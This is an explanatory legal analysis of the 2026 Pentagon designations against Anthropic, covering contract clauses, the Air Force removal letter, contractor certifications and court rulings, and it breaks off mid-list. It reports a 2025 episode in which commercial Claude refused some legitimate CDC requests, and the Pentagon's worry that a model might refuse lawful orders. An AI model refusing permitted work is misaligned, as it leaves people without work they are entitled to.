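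Large companies could try to separate their military and civilian work. O'Brien and Toropin reported in March that Microsoft's lawyers had studied the designation and concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense. Separating the work is easier for a company whose military staff have their own computers and networks. A contractor that had bought one coding assistant for all its engineers would have to block it for some of them and make sure nobody moved military code to a computer where the assistant still worked.

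Some organizations chose a simpler rule. Washburn (2026), in *DoD, NSF update policies on restricted entities*, told researchers at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln that the Pentagon had prohibited the use of Anthropic's AI platforms "in connection with" its funding, but instructed anyone who had or expected to receive Pentagon funding to stop using Anthropic platforms altogether. Read literally, this instruction barred a professor waiting to hear about a Pentagon grant from using Claude to prepare a lecture. The university posted the notice on September 2, weeks after the Air Force had told its largest contractors to stand by.

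## Could the letter oblige contractors to remove the software?

The letter alone probably could not oblige contractors to remove the software. A contractor's duties come from its contracts, and a letter announcing a policy does not change them. To make removal binding, the Air Force needed either an existing contract clause that required it or a contract change issued by a contracting officer, which could entitle the company to more money or time.

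No public account reports who signed the July letter or which law, if any, it cited. The letter was binding if a contracting officer sent it with a signed change to each company's contract. AFRL's July 9 notice suggests that the contracts had not yet been changed, because the laboratory set an early deadline partly to leave time for those changes.

In mid-July the Pentagon had two formal findings against Anthropic. A court had blocked the one under Section 3252, but the one under FASCSA was in force.

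### What Section 3252 allows

The U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* defines that risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system or "maliciously introduce unwanted function" at any stage from design to maintenance.

Only the secretaries of defense, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force have the power to act on such a risk. A secretary must first consult procurement officials and find in writing that using the power is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The secretary must then send Congress a summary of the risk assessment and explain why less intrusive measures would not work.

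The Pentagon's rules, reissued in July as the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), are stricter. They require a joint recommendation from the Pentagon's acquisition chief and its chief information officer, a step Congress dropped from the law in 2024. They also bar a service from delegating the power below its top acquisition official, so AFRL could not have used it alone. The Air Force secretary could have made a separate finding against Anthropic, but no public report mentions one.

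The law covers only national security systems. These include intelligence, command and weapons systems, systems for making or breaking codes, classified systems, and others critical to military or intelligence missions. Routine payroll, finance, logistics or personnel software generally does not count, so the law would not ordinarily cover the Air Force parts-ordering system in the earlier example.

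Even for a weapon, a secretary's powers are limited to deciding who gets work. The secretary can reject a bidder that fails a supply chain standard or scores badly on supply chain risk, refuse consent to a subcontract, or direct a contractor not to consider a particular supplier for a subcontract. None of these powers lets the secretary order a contractor to delete software from its computers.

Two provisions of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's additions to the federal purchasing rules, apply the law to companies. DFARS's *Notice of Supply Chain Risk* (2022), section 252.239-7017, warns bidders that the government may use these powers and may consider secret intelligence about their suppliers. DFARS's *Supply Chain Risk* (2022), section 252.239-7018, goes into the contract itself and requires the contractor to "mitigate supply chain risk" in whatever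 it provides to the government. This clause names no supplier and sets no deadline, and its definition of information technology excludes equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract". A coding assistant bought for a company's own engineers could well fit that exception.

*Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect*, published by the law firm Mayer Brown on March 10, 2026, warned that using Anthropic's products on a contract with the 7018 clause might breach the duty to mitigate, even if nobody had told the contractor to stop. That advice was sensible at the time, but it lost most of its force once a court stopped the Pentagon from relying on its finding that Anthropic was a risk.

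### One designation blocked, the other in force

Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco issued the March 26 preliminary injunction, which blocked the Section 3252 designation and the February 27 posts by Trump and Hegseth while the case continued. She found that Anthropic would probably succeed in showing that the government had punished it for its speech and denied it a fair process.

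Lin also doubted that Section 3252 covered the dispute. According to Wiley Connect's summary of her reasoning, Congress wrote the law to deal with sabotage by adversaries, and the law did not let the Pentagon designate a domestic supplier for publicly criticizing the Pentagon's views. The Pentagon had also failed to give reasoned consideration to less intrusive measures. It had done business with Anthropic for more than a year on the terms it now called dangerous, which Lin thought cast doubt on its security concerns.

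The government appealed, but in mid-July the appeal was on hold and the injunction remained in effect, according to Mayer Brown.

The FASCSA designation, meanwhile, remained in effect. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic's request to suspend it during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. They did not decide whether the designation was lawful. They accepted that Anthropic had raised "substantial challenges" and would probably suffer some irreparable harm, so they sped up the case and heard argument on May 19. They had still not ruled when the Air Force sent its letter.

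Lin could not have blocked the FASCSA designation, because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive power to review it. Her order stopped the Pentagon from carrying out a separate designation, so the Air Force could cite FASCSA in July without defying her, provided that FASCSA supported its request.

### Whether FASCSA reached contractors

FASCSA is broader than Section 3252. Its definition of supply chain risk, reproduced in the government's *FAR Overhaul* text, refers to sabotage by "any person", not just an adversary, and includes extracting data. The act applies to almost any information technology, including cloud services and products with "embedded or incidental" technology. It would cover the parts-ordering system and a product in which another company had embedded Claude.

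Hegseth used 41 U.S.C. § 4713, the part of FASCSA that lets the head of one agency act against a supplier. The U.S. Code ordinarily requires the agency to notify the supplier, allow 30 days for a response and, as under Section 3252, make findings on necessity and less intrusive measures. The Pentagon's letter to Anthropic applied the designation to all of the company's affiliates and every product the law covered, but only in Pentagon procurements.

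Three provisions of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main federal purchasing rules, deal with FASCSA orders:

- FAR 52.204-28 is for purchasing schedules and other contracts that several agencies share.
- FAR 52.204-29 requires bidders to search SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for orders and to disclose any prohibited product they would supply or use.
- FAR 52.204-30 contains the prohibition and the duties that continue during the contract.

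Federal Acquisition Regulation clause 52.204-30, *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders—Prohibition* (2023), bars a contractor from providing or using a prohibited product "as part of the performance of the contract". The contractor must check SAM.gov for new orders at least every three months. If a new order could affect its suppliers, the contractor must make a "reasonable inquiry", which means looking for information it already has and does not require an audit.

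A contractor that finds a prohibited product must report it within three business days, identifying the contract, the product and the supplier. Within another ten business days, it must describe what it is doing about the problem and how it will prevent a repeat. It must also pass most of these duties on to its subcontractors. A contractor that found Claude in its contract work on Monday, July 13, would have had until Thursday, July 16, to report it, more than two weeks before AFRL's reporting deadline.

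The Anthropic designation probably did not trigger any of these duties, though, because they depend on a "FASCSA order". The Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body, must normally recommend such an order before the government publishes it on SAM.gov, according to JD Supra's *Understanding the Potential Anthropic Ban*. Hegseth had acted under the separate power in § 4713, and Wiley Connect reported in April that the government had issued no FASCSA exclusion order against Anthropic.

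Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* likewise says that the existing clauses mainly implement council orders. A rule to write single-agency actions under § 4713 into contracts was only a proposal, published on June 23 and open for comment until July 23. Under that proposal, bidders and contractors would find the actions in the solicitation (the government's request for bids) or on SAM.gov, according to *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule* (Cassidy, Fein and colleagues, 2026).

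Other lawyers disagreed or did not separate the two routes. Mayer Brown and A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* both treated 52.204-30 as the clause that applied the designation to contractors. Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Challenges DoW’s Supply Chain Risk Designation* appeared to count the designation as the second FASCSA order, after one against the Swiss cybersecurity firm Acronis in September 2025.

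Hogan Lovells' reading fits the clause better. The government would have had less need for a new rule if the old clause already covered § 4713 actions, although officials sometimes write rules to clarify what they think is already true. Under Hogan Lovells' reading, the designation allowed the Pentagon to keep Anthropic out of its contracts and subcontracts, but 52.204-30 did not require contractors to search for Claude, report it or remove it.

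### When the Air Force needed to change the contract

Even if the designation counted as a FASCSA order, most existing contracts would have needed a change before the ban applied. Under 52.204-30, an order issued after the solicitation binds the contractor only if the government adds it by amending the solicitation or modifying the contract. The duties to inquire and report apply even without that step. A company with an older contract might therefore have had to tell the Pentagon that it was using Claude but still been free to use it.

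Some contracts did not contain the clause. The government introduced it for solicitations issued on or after December 4, 2023 (Federal Register, 2023), and required contracting officers to add it only to certain older contracts. Weapons programs can run for decades, so some contracts without the clause may still be in force. Newer Pentagon contracts might instead contain FAR 52.240-91, which combines several supply chain bans in one clause.

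Under the *FAR Overhaul* text, a contracting officer has up to six months to add a new order once the program office decides the contract needs it. AFRL gave its contractors 54 days to remove the products. That deadline could work only if contracting officers moved much faster than the rules required, or if companies removed the products without waiting for contracting officers to act.

A faster order was possible only on contracts meant for several agencies. On those, clause 52.204-30 requires the contractor to remove a prohibited product "promptly" after the contracting officer gives notice. A letter from that officer could be enough if the Anthropic designation counted as an order. Few contracts for building a particular aircraft or missile would be of this type.

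The Air Force could also have used its ordinary power as a customer instead of either designation. At the March hearing before Lin, the government's lawyers said the Pentagon could decide that it did not want contractors to use Claude even as a tool, but that such an order would not come from the Section 3252 designation. Lin's injunction left the Pentagon free to change suppliers and did not prevent such an order.

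Many fixed-price contracts let the contracting officer order certain changes without the contractor's agreement, as long as the changes stay within the general scope of the work. Contracts for commercial products usually require both sides to agree. A program manager, or an office that only issues policy letters, normally lacks the authority to change either kind of contract.

A change that makes the work slower or more expensive may entitle the contractor to an "equitable adjustment", meaning a higher price, a later delivery date or both. If the fighter team in the earlier example lost three weeks while its company approved and installed another coding assistant, the company could ask for three more weeks and the cost of the extra work. It would need to show that the government's direction caused the delay, so Mayer Brown advised contractors to record the technical effects, labor and lost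 time.

A company that removed Claude only because it had received the July letter would have a weaker claim. The government could argue that nobody with authority had ordered the change, or that an existing clause already prohibited Claude, so the company had only done what its contract required. Mayer Brown therefore advised contractors facing an unclear directive to have the contracting officer confirm its scope and legal basis before doing anything irreversible.

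Refusing a valid change is risky too, because a contractor that disagrees with a contracting officer generally has to keep working and pursue its claim later. Hogan Lovells noted that the June proposals would state this duty more clearly. The contractor could also ask for a waiver. Under 52.204-30, it can request one itself when the government adds a new order to its contract, but the contracting officer can decline to pursue the request.

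The letter could still put great pressure on a company that had no legal duty to obey it. A&O Shearman wrote that § 4713 allows the Pentagon to find that a contractor relying on a designated supplier is not a "responsible source" for future awards. The designation was still in force, so the threat to a company's Pentagon business that the Times reported had some basis. A large contractor could fear losing future contracts even if its current ones did not require it to remove the software.

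### The limits the government accepted

In the March ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026), Lin gave the example that, under Hegseth's February 27 post, a company that used Claude to run its customer service chatbot could not have been a defense contractor.

The government's lawyers defended a narrower ban. They told Lin that the Section 3252 designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular piece of Pentagon work, and that it would not stop a Pentagon contractor from using Claude for commercial customers or other federal agencies. According to A&O Shearman, they agreed that a contractor could write software for a Pentagon national security system using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, under a general license.

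That last concession almost exactly describes the fighter team. The table shows whether each legal basis could have required the three teams in the earlier example to give up their assistant.

| Legal basis | Position in mid-July | Fighter software | Air Force parts-ordering system | Civilian airliner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3252 | Blocked | No, by the government's own account | No | No |
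| FASCSA, through FAR 52.204-30 | Designation in force; effect on contractors disputed | Arguably, usually after a contract modification | Arguably, usually after a contract modification | No |
| Ordinary contract change | Available | Yes, perhaps at the Pentagon's expense | Yes, perhaps at the Pentagon's expense | Very unlikely |

FASCSA gives the Pentagon a better argument on the fighter and the parts system because clause 52.204-30 covers products a contractor uses in its work, even if it never delivers them. A&O Shearman thought an "aggressive" reading of the clause could cover even the use of Claude Code that the government had allowed under Section 3252. The airliner is different because the government had accepted that neither designation barred purely commercial use.

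An order to remove Anthropic's products from everything a contractor owned would therefore have gone beyond both designations. An order limited to software "for weapons and control systems", as the Times described it, would have been easier to defend, but that phrase is closer to the scope of Section 3252, the basis Lin had blocked, than to FASCSA's.

### The Pentagon's case for a broad removal

The Pentagon's central argument was that it "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models", as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded in its August ruling against the designation. On this view, a company that wants to limit lawful military uses might interfere with a use it dislikes, and the military should not wait to see whether it does. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump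 think tank, similarly argued that the court had given too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

The Pentagon had somewhat more reason to worry about its contractors than about its own staff. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, had a monitoring system that could not intervene or change the model's behavior, and Anthropic could not see the monitoring results. The commercial version, which a contractor with an ordinary license would probably have used, had safeguards that could detect activity Anthropic considered harmful and sometimes intervene.

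The government repeatedly cited a 2025 episode in which commercial Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and its technology suppliers to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency thought the limits were malicious or even careless. The episode shows that Claude can refuse legitimate government work, as other companies' models can too. It is much weaker evidence of sabotage, which is the danger both laws describe.

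Contractors also had a practical reason to search widely, since one that looked only at its Anthropic subscriptions would miss Claude inside other suppliers' products. But a company can search everywhere and then remove only what it uses for Pentagon work.

Some requests went beyond what the contracts required. Mayer Brown saw demands sent to companies whose contracts contained neither the FAR clause nor the DFARS one. Some prime contractors offered their subcontractors a form certifying that a "comprehensive audit" had found no Anthropic products, although the inquiry required by FAR 52.204-30 need not include an audit. The prime contractors may have wanted protection in case their own certificates proved wrong.

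Congress had passed no law about Claude like the wider ban it wrote for some Chinese equipment in 2018. Section 889 of that year's defense law restricts government contracts with companies that use certain equipment from Huawei, ZTE and other Chinese suppliers, even outside their government work. JD Supra's *Don’t Panic! How Federal Contractors Should Navigate the Anthropic Designation* contrasted Section 889's clear text, clauses and timelines with the two paragraphs of "boilerplate" in the Pentagon's letter to Anthropic.

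The objection is legally strong, but the Air Force could still ask for more than it could compel, and a contractor could still agree in order to keep a customer. On August 3, four weeks before AFRL's removal deadline, National Law Review's *The Government's Attempted Anthropic Ban* (2026) advised contractors to find out where they used Claude and prepare a replacement, but said they did not necessarily have to stop using Claude yet. It also told them to watch for contract modifications and new agency memoranda.

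## What did contractors have to do to comply?

A contractor that chose to comply had to find every use of Anthropic's products, report what it found, remove or replace the products, and certify in writing that they were gone. The Professional Services Council, a trade group for several hundred technology companies and defense contractors, had described much the same work in March. Its spokesperson said in Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026) that companies at every level would have to "assess reliance, scrub supply chains, attest to compliance" and stay in close touch with contracting officers.

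### Finding every use

A company's own Claude subscriptions were the easiest to find because someone was paying for them, but even those could be scattered. National Law Review pointed out that different parts of a company often start using AI tools on their own, for anything from writing code to drafting proposals and technical documents. A central IT department might know about only some of these tools.

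Claude was harder to spot inside other companies' products. The law firm Taft, in *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026), told contractors to check online software services, developer tools and AI "copilots" as well as their direct connections to Claude. In March, The Decoder reported that Microsoft offered Claude through Microsoft 365, GitHub and its AI Foundry; Google offered it through Vertex AI; and Amazon offered it through Bedrock and GovCloud.

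Several of these services offer a choice of models, so a contractor could pay for one without using Claude. The contractor had to find out which model each program was calling, from its settings, its usage logs or the vendor. The vendor might have to ask its own supplier. It might also switch models later without telling customers, so an accurate list could soon be out of date.

Code that Claude had helped to write was harder still to trace. Four technology trade groups wrote in a joint June court brief supporting Anthropic that contractors often could not tell whether a given line of code had come from Claude, and could not cleanly remove it once it was part of a product (Industry Trade Associations, 2026). The first claim is plausible because, although some coding tools label their changes in a project's history, code that an engineer copies from a chat window carries no label. A company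 that feared a broad reading of the order might still have wanted to know how much of this code it had.

The groups said the question for their members was "is Claude touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract?" Members had to check each contract separately, because the same tool could be part of the work on one and unrelated to another.

The inventory was useful even to a company that planned to keep using Claude. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation in September. If new instructions followed the ruling, a company with a current list would have had much less to do.

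### Reporting it

Breaking Defense reported that AFRL's contractors filed their reports, due on August 1, through a Microsoft-hosted online form that anyone could open. It did not describe the form's questions. It warned that even taking the inventory and reporting it accurately could be complicated.

Other contractors had less time than the 23 days AFRL allowed. In an April brief to the D.C. Circuit, trade groups said the Pentagon was pressing their members to start complying "within days or weeks", well before the 180-day deadline (Industry Trade Associations, 2026). They did not name the offices or companies involved. No public report gives a separate Army or Navy removal deadline.

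### Passing the requirement to suppliers

A prime contractor could search its own computers but not its suppliers', so it had to ask them. The drone maker General Atomics did so in April, three months before the AFRL notice. Its letter to suppliers appears to be the only such letter a prime contractor has made public.

In a very short letter, General Atomics told suppliers to follow the Pentagon memo and asked them to review every order they had from the company. It might contact them later to confirm that they had complied, and it asked them to answer any inquiry "quickly and accurately".

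General Atomics included no form, set no deadline of its own, and left each supplier to work out what the memo meant for its business. A machine shop that made drone brackets and used Claude to answer emails would have struggled to tell from the letter whether it had to do anything. General Atomics also said the letter did not change the terms of any order, so delivery dates still applied to a supplier that fell behind while replacing Claude.

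General Atomics demanded less than other prime contractors did in the forms they were sending out by July. It may have followed up with something more detailed, but no later notice from the company is public.

### Removing or replacing Claude

Replacing Claude could be quick if a vendor offered several models. National Law Review advised contractors to ask whether they could turn Claude off in a product or switch to another model. If so, an administrator might be able to make the change in a few minutes.

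Installing a new model can be quick. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir as saying it was "simple to swap out the models". A Pentagon official said the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. But the Pentagon and Palantir already had platforms designed to run several companies' models, which many contractors lacked.

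Changing what a company had built around Claude took longer. Taft warned that contractors would have to rework their internal tools and prompts, the written instructions that a program sends to a model. For example, if a program uses Claude to list the part numbers in a maintenance report, another model may format the list differently or add a sentence of explanation, and the next program may then fail. Engineers have to rewrite the prompt and test it on old reports before relying on it again.

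On a classified system, the new model also needs security approval. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that software changes there could be "excruciating", and that even installing Microsoft Office took "months and months and months". She also worried that people who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong might keep checking for those mistakes and miss the different ones its replacement made.

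The Industry Trade Associations gave the longest public estimate, writing that some members would need at least six months of development and model training to replace Claude with something equally secure. A company that started on July 9, the date of the AFRL notice, would have finished in January 2027 at the earliest, more than four months after AFRL's deadline. Many members had found no workable substitute for some of their uses. Some used Claude to find security flaws in their products or to test whether the products met government-required security standards. Removing it could delay the approvals they needed to sell to the Pentagon.

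These groups had reason to stress the difficulty, since they were asking a court to strike down the designation. They named no companies and did not break down the six months. In April they blamed the costs on the FASCSA designation, and in June they blamed the same costs, in nearly the same words, on the blocked Section 3252 designation. The briefs are therefore better evidence of what replacing Claude involved than of which legal order made companies do it.

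The burden was probably heaviest for software firms that had built products on Claude, especially small ones with few engineers to spare. The trade groups were describing companies that had built such products, so their account is consistent with Lockheed's expectation of "minimal impacts."

Some companies had started removing Claude months before the July letter. An investor in defense technology companies told Capital Brief in March that most of them worked on large defense contracts and were "very strict in their interpretation of the requirements". Companies that had dropped Claude by then had little left to remove in July. But they had acted before the Pentagon decided what it wanted, and would probably have found it hard to recover their costs from the government.

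No contractor, trade group or government office appears to have published a dollar figure for the removal. The total would be hard to calculate because most of the expense is engineers' time, repeated tests and lawyers' fees, which companies rarely report separately. Savings from canceled subscriptions would also have to be subtracted.

### Certifying the result

Finally, contractors had to send a written statement to the contracting officer or the prime contractor. Mayer Brown, which advises contractors, gave the fullest account of these statements in its July 15 bulletin. The bulletin described requests from across the Pentagon, not only from the Air Force. Mayer Brown did not publish the forms, so the bulletin does not establish what an Air Force certificate looked like.

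The requests differed in their deadlines, their scope and the form of answer they required. On the simplest ones, a contractor ticked a box to confirm that it "does" or "does not" use Anthropic's products on a covered contract. Mayer Brown had seen one worded so badly that a contractor could arguably have ticked either box. A sentence such as "The contractor does / does not confirm that it does not use Claude" would have that effect. A company that doesn't use Claude should choose "does", but an employee in a hurry could easily choose "does not".

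Other contractors had to fill in long questionnaires, usually from a prime contractor. They had to state:

- whether they used Anthropic's products or models directly;
- whether anything they delivered ran on Anthropic's technology;
- whether any subcontractor or vendor further down the chain used it for the work;
- whether they planned to adopt it in the future;
- whether they could remove it completely, and by when.

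The question about future plans is probably there because such a certificate describes a company's software only on the day someone signs it.

Some prime contractors used a "comprehensive audit" form that covered both a subcontractor's internal systems and its vendors. A subcontractor that found Anthropic products had to attach a plan to remove them all by a fixed date. The form had no option for a company that found Claude only in its civilian work and wanted to keep using it there.

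Many of the questionnaires ended with a certification of accuracy that cited the False Statements Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1001. Under that law, knowingly and willfully making a materially false statement in a matter within federal jurisdiction is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. An honest mistake is not enough for a conviction, but a manager who certified a "comprehensive audit" knowing that nobody had carried one out could be prosecuted. It was also risky to answer for a vendor that had not yet replied.

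Mayer Brown advised contractors not to certify more than they had checked. A careful answer would name the contract, the Anthropic product and where the company used it, and would explain how removal would affect cost and schedule. A company that planned to keep Claude for civilian work could add why that work fell outside the request. Such an answer takes longer than ticking a box, and a prime contractor collecting hundreds of forms might well reject it if it did not fit the form. Even so, a subcontractor would usually be better off arguing over the form than signing a false certification.

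### A hypothetical subcontractor

The following company is hypothetical. It has 80 employees and writes software that tests the guidance computer of an Air Force missile. It also builds an appointment system for a group of hospitals. In July 2026 it uses Claude in three ways:

- The missile team writes its test software with a coding tool that runs on Claude.
- All employees report computer problems through a help-desk product, bought from another firm, that uses Claude to draft replies.
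- The hospital team uses Claude through a separate account to build the appointment system.

The table shows what the company would have to do under each type of request.

| Request | Coding tool | Help-desk product | Hospital project |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFRL notice, read literally | Report by August 1, remove by September 1 | Report by August 1, remove by September 1 | Report by August 1, remove by September 1 |
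| July letter, as reported | Probably remove by September 1 | Probably keep | Keep |
| Checkbox about use on a Pentagon contract | Report | Unclear | Keep, with nothing to report |
| Prime contractor's questionnaire | Report, and say when it could be removed | Report if it supports the missile work | Keep, but report if the questions cover the whole company |
| Prime contractor's "comprehensive audit" form | Report and promise removal | Report and promise removal | Report and promise removal |
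| Notice like General Atomics' | Remove, and report if asked | Unclear | Keep |

The coding tool is the clearest case because the missile team uses it to do the contracted work. The company would ask its prime contractor to confirm the instruction in writing. It would choose another tool, record the hours the change took, and then block the old tool on the missile team's computers. Code the engineers had already accepted would probably stay unless the prime contractor asked about it specifically.

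The help-desk product is harder to classify. When a missile engineer reports that a test program won't start, Claude reads a message about military work but contributes nothing to the missile. Under Anthropic's narrow reading of the designation, the company could keep the product, but a cautious prime contractor might disagree. The company could ask the vendor to turn Claude off, which would solve the problem if the product worked without it. If the vendor refused, the company could disclose the product and explain what it did, or give the missile team another way to report problems.

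The company should have been able to keep using Claude on the hospital project, since the government had told the courts that the designations did not cover purely commercial work. But even after removing the coding tool and the help-desk product, it could not truthfully certify on the audit form that it had no Anthropic products, because the hospital team would still be using Claude. The form's other option would commit the company to removing Claude from the hospital project too. The company could send back a narrower statement covering only the missile contract, but if the prime contractor insisted on the original wording, it would have to give up either Claude or the missile work.

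The company might also receive several of these requests in the same week, as Mayer Brown reported real contractors were. By September it could correctly answer "does not use" on a form about the missile contract and "uses" on one about the whole company. Anyone who later compared the two forms might suspect a false statement, so the company would need to keep a copy of each request with its answer.

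## Why did the Air Force suspend the instruction, and what happened next?

The Air Force probably suspended the instruction because two courts were about to decide whether the ban on Anthropic was lawful. However, the public passages of its message do not explain the suspension, and the reporters who saw the message emphasized the military's dependence on Anthropic more. By late September the two courts had issued opposite rulings, and the designation that mattered most to contractors was still in place.

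### The stand-by notice

About a month after the July letter, the Air Force sent the same contractors a second message telling them to "stand by". The New York Times saw a copy and quoted it in the article that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried on August 16. The Air Force told contractors that "at this time, you are not required to remove" Anthropic products that connect to the department's systems and networks. It warned that it might reverse the guidance again, depending on the outcome of the litigation.

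Contractors therefore learned at least 16 days before the September 1 deadline that it no longer applied. A company that had been about to uninstall a coding assistant could wait, but the suspension didn't help companies that had already replaced Claude. Switching back would have been rash, because the message began with "at this time", which implied that the suspension could be temporary.

The quoted sentence lifts only the requirement to remove Anthropic's software. The Air Force did not approve Anthropic's products or invite contractors to adopt more of them. It also did not excuse anyone from reporting, although the August 1 reporting date for AFRL's contractors had probably passed by then.

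The notice also did little directly for subcontractors. The hypothetical 80-person company that tests missile software would have heard from its prime contractor, not from the Air Force. If the prime contractor had already sent a "comprehensive audit" form, the form stayed in force until the prime contractor withdrew it. A company that also had Navy or Army contracts could not assume that those services had stopped too.

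When the Times asked about the apparent reversal, a Pentagon official described the Air Force guidance as temporary and the department-wide mandate to remove Anthropic's products as absolute. The two statements are compatible if the Air Force had only dropped its own early deadline. But the answer left contractors in an awkward position, because the Pentagon's September 29 deadline was still approaching. A company that needed six months to replace Claude could not sensibly wait until the last week of September to start.

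### Possible reasons for the suspension

The litigation is the only explanation supported by the Air Force's own message. In it, the Air Force warned that a court ruling could change the guidance, which comes close to saying that it was waiting for one.

Two days after hearing argument in May, the D.C. Circuit asked both sides for further briefs. In early June, Anthropic told the judges that it had received the government's decision on whether to reconsider the designation. The court then combined the company's second petition with its first and asked for another round of briefs, according to the docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Anthropic filed the last of these on August 3. After that, the judges could have ruled at any time. In San Francisco, Judge Lin was considering requests from both sides for a final decision.

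Waiting also had little downside for the Air Force, which could send the instruction again if it won in court. If it had enforced removal on September 1 and lost a few weeks later, contractors might have asked it to pay for unnecessary work.

But both cases were already pending in mid-July, when the Air Force sent the original letter. The litigation explains why it would want to wait, but not why it changed its mind within a month. Two possible explanations, both guesses, are that officials expected a ruling before September and then gave up on getting one in time, or that the lawyers handling the cases learned of the letter only after it had gone out.

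The Times offered a different explanation. It wrote that the changing instructions reflected "Hegseth's dilemma," because he wanted to punish Anthropic without weakening the military, and the company's products were used throughout the defense industry. This is the newspaper's own interpretation, not one it attributed to anyone in the Air Force.

Some evidence supports this explanation. Trade groups had told the courts that certain companies would need at least six months to replace Claude. The reports due on August 1 could have given the Air Force its first reasonably full list of what it stood to lose, shortly before it told contractors to stand by. Vincent reported that in September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, admitted that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" and called that a mistake.

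But Michael was talking about the Pentagon's own systems, which were already moving to other models. Lockheed, the only recipient of the letter that the Times named, expected "minimal impacts". If a few programs depended heavily on Claude, the Air Force could have given them more time, or moved its deadline four weeks to match the Pentagon's. Instead it suspended the requirement for everyone and set no new date. That looks more like waiting for an outside event than solving a technical problem.

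The Times also called the episode an example of "chaos", and the differing forms and deadlines that Mayer Brown had seen in July partly support that description. But the Pentagon official who answered the Times knew about the notice and treated it as deliberate. Confusion may explain the July letter better than it explains the suspension, since an office could easily have set a deadline without asking how it fitted with the court cases.

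Most likely, the Air Force waited mainly because the courts might soon change the legal position, and also because Claude was difficult to replace. Nobody in the Air Force has publicly confirmed this.

### The NSA and Mythos

While contractors were searching their systems for Claude, the National Security Agency (NSA) was still using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect military networks, is part of the Defense Department. Officials told the Times that the agency had permission to use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis.

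Anthropic announced Mythos barely two months after its break with Hegseth. The model is unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them, so it is useful for both defending networks and breaking into them. The Pentagon had just barred itself from using it, and a former official told the Times that "panic set in."

The NSA was using Mythos to test the military's own defenses and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Its senior officials argued that losing Mythos would make it far harder to find and fix flaws in the Pentagon's systems. A senior official who had recently left the government said shutting off the model would have been "unilateral disarmament". The Pentagon still did not allow Claude to be used for intelligence analysis or writing code.

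*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that some of the NSA could no longer use Mythos 5. That month the government also barred foreign citizens, including some of the engineers who had built Mythos, from using it. It restored their access two weeks later without a public explanation. By August at least some of the NSA evidently had Mythos.

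It is unclear how the NSA got around the ban. The exemption in the March memo would have suited the agency, because Davies had reserved it for critical national security work with no viable alternative, and few models could match Mythos at the time. But the Times did not report that the NSA had applied for an exemption. Officials may have thought the ban did not cover "experimental" use.

The NSA's access makes it harder to believe that the Pentagon regarded Anthropic as a saboteur, because an agency that feared hidden sabotage would probably not use the company's most capable model on its own defenses. Lin drew a similar conclusion from the government's talks with Anthropic about using Mythos in sensitive work.

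The Pentagon could reasonably keep Claude out of operations and still experiment with Mythos, at least if it feared that a model might refuse an order. A refusal during a test would delay an analyst's work, while one during a missile attack could lead to deaths. This defense fits the argument on which the government won in September much better than it fits the government's original warning about sabotage.

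The Mythos episode shows that the Pentagon would make an exception to its "absolute" mandate for something it could not replace. It is weaker evidence about the Air Force's motives, because a controlled experiment at the NSA has little in common with a help-desk program at a missile supplier.

### How far the Pentagon had removed Claude

Officials told the Times in August that the Pentagon had nearly finished removing Anthropic's software from its own systems. They said close to 100% of the military systems that once used the government version of Claude had switched to other companies' models, and that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools in Maven, the Palantir system that analyzes intelligence and suggests targets for airstrikes.

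Michael's September 10 estimate was about 90%, lower than the officials' estimate in August, which is odd if the removal was progressing. The two estimates may measure different things, since a department could switch nearly all its systems while a few large ones still accounted for a tenth of the work. The officials may also have rounded up. Michael's figure is more useful because he gave it under his name and said when the rest would be done.

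The two accounts agree on Maven, but both come from Pentagon officials, who had a strong incentive to show that the military could manage without Anthropic. Neither figure covers contractors' own software or, apparently, the NSA's experiments with Mythos.

Replacement models were not always as helpful to users. One US official with access to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, told Vincent that they paid for Claude at home and did in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed the platform rather than the models on it, because GenAI.mil could not yet work inside an email account or let users build agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for them.

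### Lin's decision of August 27

Lin issued her final decision five days before the Air Force's original deadline. She granted Anthropic summary judgment on nearly all its claims, deciding them without a trial because the facts that mattered were not in dispute.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that a single four-page memorandum contained the government's entire rationale, and that officials had written it after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery. The government had largely abandoned that claim by August.

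Lin held that the government had broken the law in several ways:

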